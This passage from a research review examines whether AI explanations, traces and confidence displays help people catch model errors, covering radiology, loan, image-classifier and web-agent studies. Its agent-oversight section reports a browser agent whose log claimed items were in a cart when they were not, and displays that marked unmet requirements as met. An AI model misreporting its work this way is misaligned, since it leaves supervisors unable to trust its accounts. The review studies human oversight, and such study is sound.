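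However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned this way and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But this comparison left out cases in which the AI made the most difference, and a regression that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured the reasoning.

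Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that explaining a diagnosis helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, the radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if it came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time if it came with a brief justification or none. When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses and the first was wrong, the radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, even though doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

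*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction by showing people the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, participants were right 33.67% of the time both before and after reading the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy was 64.81% before the explanation and 62.04% after it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with explanations designed to persuade, though this analysis was exploratory.

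The largest synthesis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the smaller group of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. The gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation.

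That last result is the best statistical evidence for explanations, but it has several possible causes. Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ in other ways. The loan officer's table suggests that increased agreement alone could also produce it, since a person who agrees more often with a more accurate AI will become more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and performance on the tougher comparison, with the better of the person and the AI.

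Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, blame the design of these experiments. They reanalysed 74 older studies and found that only ten told participants in any condition whether their answers had been right. Without this feedback, people who saw explanations did worse than the better of human or AI alone by 0.31 standard deviations. With feedback they did better by 0.3, which makes sense if people need practice to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. But the estimate with feedback comes from only 24 comparisons, its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study had varied the feedback experimentally.

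Bansal and colleagues did give feedback after every answer, and their participants outperformed both the model and people working alone. They did just as well without explanations, so when a study combines feedback with explanations, a good result may not be due to the explanations. Loan officers also seldom get quick feedback. It can take years to learn whether a borrower will repay, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

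For decisions about whether to override advice, the recent evidence therefore favours making the advice more accurate. It does not show that explaining the advice makes people better at rejecting the parts that are wrong.

### Predicting the system and catching bad data

Transparency has a clearer benefit when the task is to predict what a model will do. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions. In most of the experiments, the model used either two or eight inputs, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The two-input formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

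People who saw the two-input formula predicted the model's output best, and those who saw the eight-input formula predicted it worst, behind people who saw no formula. A very short rule can therefore help an operator who has to plan for a model's behaviour, but a longer one may be worse than none. These results concern exact formulas. The evidence is mixed on whether the explanations that language models write about themselves help people predict what the models will do.

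The same experiments tested whether people notice when a model is wrong. The model greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it weighted bathrooms so heavily. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this error less than people who did not. They seem to have focused on the numbers in the formula and overlooked how unusual the apartment was.

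Two changes to the procedure removed this effect. In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's errors about as well as the others. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. The warning moved people's estimates further from the model's inflated price, and the formula had no significant effect among those who were warned.

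A clerk looking for typing errors could use the same kind of warning, since many wrong entries produce unusual files. A wrong entry that looks normal, such as an income of €32,000 instead of €52,000, would not trigger it. In theory, a sufficient condition would narrow down which entries to check. But no trial seems to have tested whether clerks find a planted error sooner with a sufficient condition, a counterfactual or an influence score.

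### Forbidden factors and defective models

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations lead people to reject a model that relies on something it should not. They trained image classifiers to use a planted cue that had nothing to do with the task. Then they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group that the model might rely on such cues. These were the median ratings of the defective models:

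| What people saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, every type of explanation made people less favourable, but none led them to reject the defective models. People who saw influential training images also gave *sound* models a median rating of 3, so the images did not help them tell sound models from defective ones. Only concept scores combined with a warning led to rejection. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept the analyst has chosen in advance, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Someone therefore has to suspect the tag before the score can show that the model relies on it.

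Adebayo and colleagues also compared the explanations themselves and found that heatmaps could show that a model relied on a visible tag if the analyst examined an image containing it. But the heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag for models that ignored it, and rarely revealed a cue such as a blurred background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some methods may reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well they do so. Even if a method scores well, people may fail to notice the cue or act on it, as the clinicians did when their heatmaps highlighted the wrong features.

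These results do not transfer directly to lending. An influence report that lists "nationality" is much easier to understand than a coloured patch on an X-ray, and an officer familiar with the law already knows that nationality is forbidden. A postcode that stands in for nationality is more like the blurred background, because it looks harmless unless the officer already suspects it. These trials did not test whether officers notice either entry. The safest way to use their results is to list the suspected factors and stand-ins first, then test each one.

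The ratings in this experiment resemble a decision to withdraw a model, but a real operator makes that decision after watching a system for weeks or months. Each clinician in the hospital trial saw only three cases with biased predictions, too few to notice that the model treats everyone over 80 alike. A report on many patients might have shown the pattern, just as a global report could have revealed the pneumonia model's low risk scores for people with asthma. No trial seems to have tested whether regular reports like these lead operators to withdraw a bad system sooner.

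### Supervising agents

A person who supervises an AI agent usually sees a trace, which is a record of its steps and stated reasons. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the traces of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks and could step in at any time. The results were still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes, and 10 of 12 attempts to compare ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which recorded three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two.

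For the third study, the researchers designed a display that listed the requirements of the task, marked whether the agent had met each one, stated the agent's assumptions and linked all of this to the relevant steps. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct, and half of the answers were wrong. They were right in 37 of 48 judgements (77%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary trace.

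With the new display, participants took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271 when they recognized a wrong answer. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that the researchers based the marks on the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly classified a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick.

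*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming. An agent gave 36 participants code that was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants who missed a silent defect were often highly confident. Some had run only general checks that could not reveal the defect, and others had misread evidence of it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and should be more closely involved while the agent is running. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, found that some developers begin oversight even earlier, when they configure an agent and plan its work, and that their methods are improvised and keep changing. Controlled trials would have to show whether earlier oversight catches more errors, and whether tools that trace an agent's statement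 to its source, or replay a suspicious step, help a human supervisor. So far, researchers have mostly judged such tools by how well they find the right step, which doesn't show what a hurried person will do with the result.

### How much detail to show

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Broniatowski (2021) draws on psychology to distinguish two things people can take from a model's output. The report uses "explanation" for a detailed account of how the model produced the output, and "gist" for the simple meaning that matters for a decision. When a car's engine light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the gist is that the driver should see a mechanic.

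Broniatowski recommends giving decision-makers only as much detail as the decision requires, and relating it to the purpose of the system. Technical staff who have to repair a model need the detailed account. People also differ in how well they can derive the gist from details, so one report will not suit everyone. For the refused loan applicant, the details are the scores of 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24, and the gist is that she needs a higher income and either a long credit record or a home.

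The apartment experiments support the advice to leave things out, since people did worst with the longest formula. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a problem with this advice in their second study, which tried three ways of condensing an agent's trace. Participants detected the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's overall process and the most with a list of the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. One step can go wrong in a reasonable process, and a summary may omit that step.

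The right amount of detail therefore depends on whether the operator is acting on a result or checking it. An officer advising an applicant needs the gist, while one who suspects an error needs the entry, document or step where it might be. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them. This would serve both officers, though the researchers did not test it. The officer would still have to know when to ask, and the participants who missed silent defects felt no need to look further.

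### Showing uncertainty or evidence instead

If explanations mostly make people agree with the AI more, a system could instead show how likely it is to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this with 110 people in five groups. In four groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better in some groups than in others. People averaged about 55% accuracy before seeing the AI's advice. Afterwards, the averages in these four groups ranged from 67% to 78%, and were higher when the AI's confidence was more informative. In the fifth group, the AI was right only 55% of the time, yet people reached 78%, presumably because they could tell when to follow it.

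This works only if the model's confidence is trustworthy. Neural networks are often badly calibrated, so answers given with 90% confidence may be right much less than 90% of the time. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence scores before showing them. The scores also don't reveal confident errors. A lender's model that has learned to mark down applicants of one nationality could do so with high confidence every time.

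A past error rate is simpler, but it doesn't show which predictions are wrong. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but they still misjudged two thirds of the cases where its prediction was wrong. An error rate for similar cases, such as self-employed applicants with short credit records, should help more. The bank would need enough past cases of each kind to calculate it, and the trials did not test whether officers would use it well.

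A system can also show the evidence itself, such as the payslip from which it read an income, so that the officer can check the entry without knowing how the model works. People who checked the browser agent's answers liked having links to the original websites, but the display that included these links did not clearly make them more accurate. The evidence is also limited to what the system found, and several participants wanted to search for themselves because they couldn't tell what the agent had missed.

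*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) gives defenders of explanations a good reply to the experiments in which explanations failed. It reanalyses the review-judging experiment and another on spotting deceptive texts. In the review experiment, the explanations contained little that could add to people's own judgement, so it is not surprising that they did not help. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The paper also estimates that people could gain roughly 10% to 15% in accuracy over seeing the AI's prediction alone if explanations helped them use all the information in the texts. On this view, an explanation is worth showing when it gives people relevant information they would not have noticed themselves.

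A loan officer who doesn't know the lender's rule can read an applicant's file but can't see from it that a higher income alone would not be enough. She could learn this from a counterfactual explanation. She may also have to give the applicant reasons, which a confidence score cannot supply. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) recommends that loan officers compare the AI's explanation with their usual criteria, decide whether to follow or override it, and record how it affected the decision. But it also warns that explanations added afterwards can create undue confidence, and cites research in which experts trusted explanations that matched their existing beliefs, whether or not the explanations were faithful to the model.

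A bank can measure the effect on its own officers by including applications with known wrong advice in a trial and showing the explanation to only half of the officers. Suppose officers normally accept half of the wrong advice, and the bank hopes that an explanation will reduce this to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, it needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.1<sup>2</sup> ≈ 384

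wrong recommendations with the explanation and as many without it. It needs more if each officer judges many cases, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. The bank should also include correct advice, since an explanation that made officers reject everything would pass a test made up only of errors.
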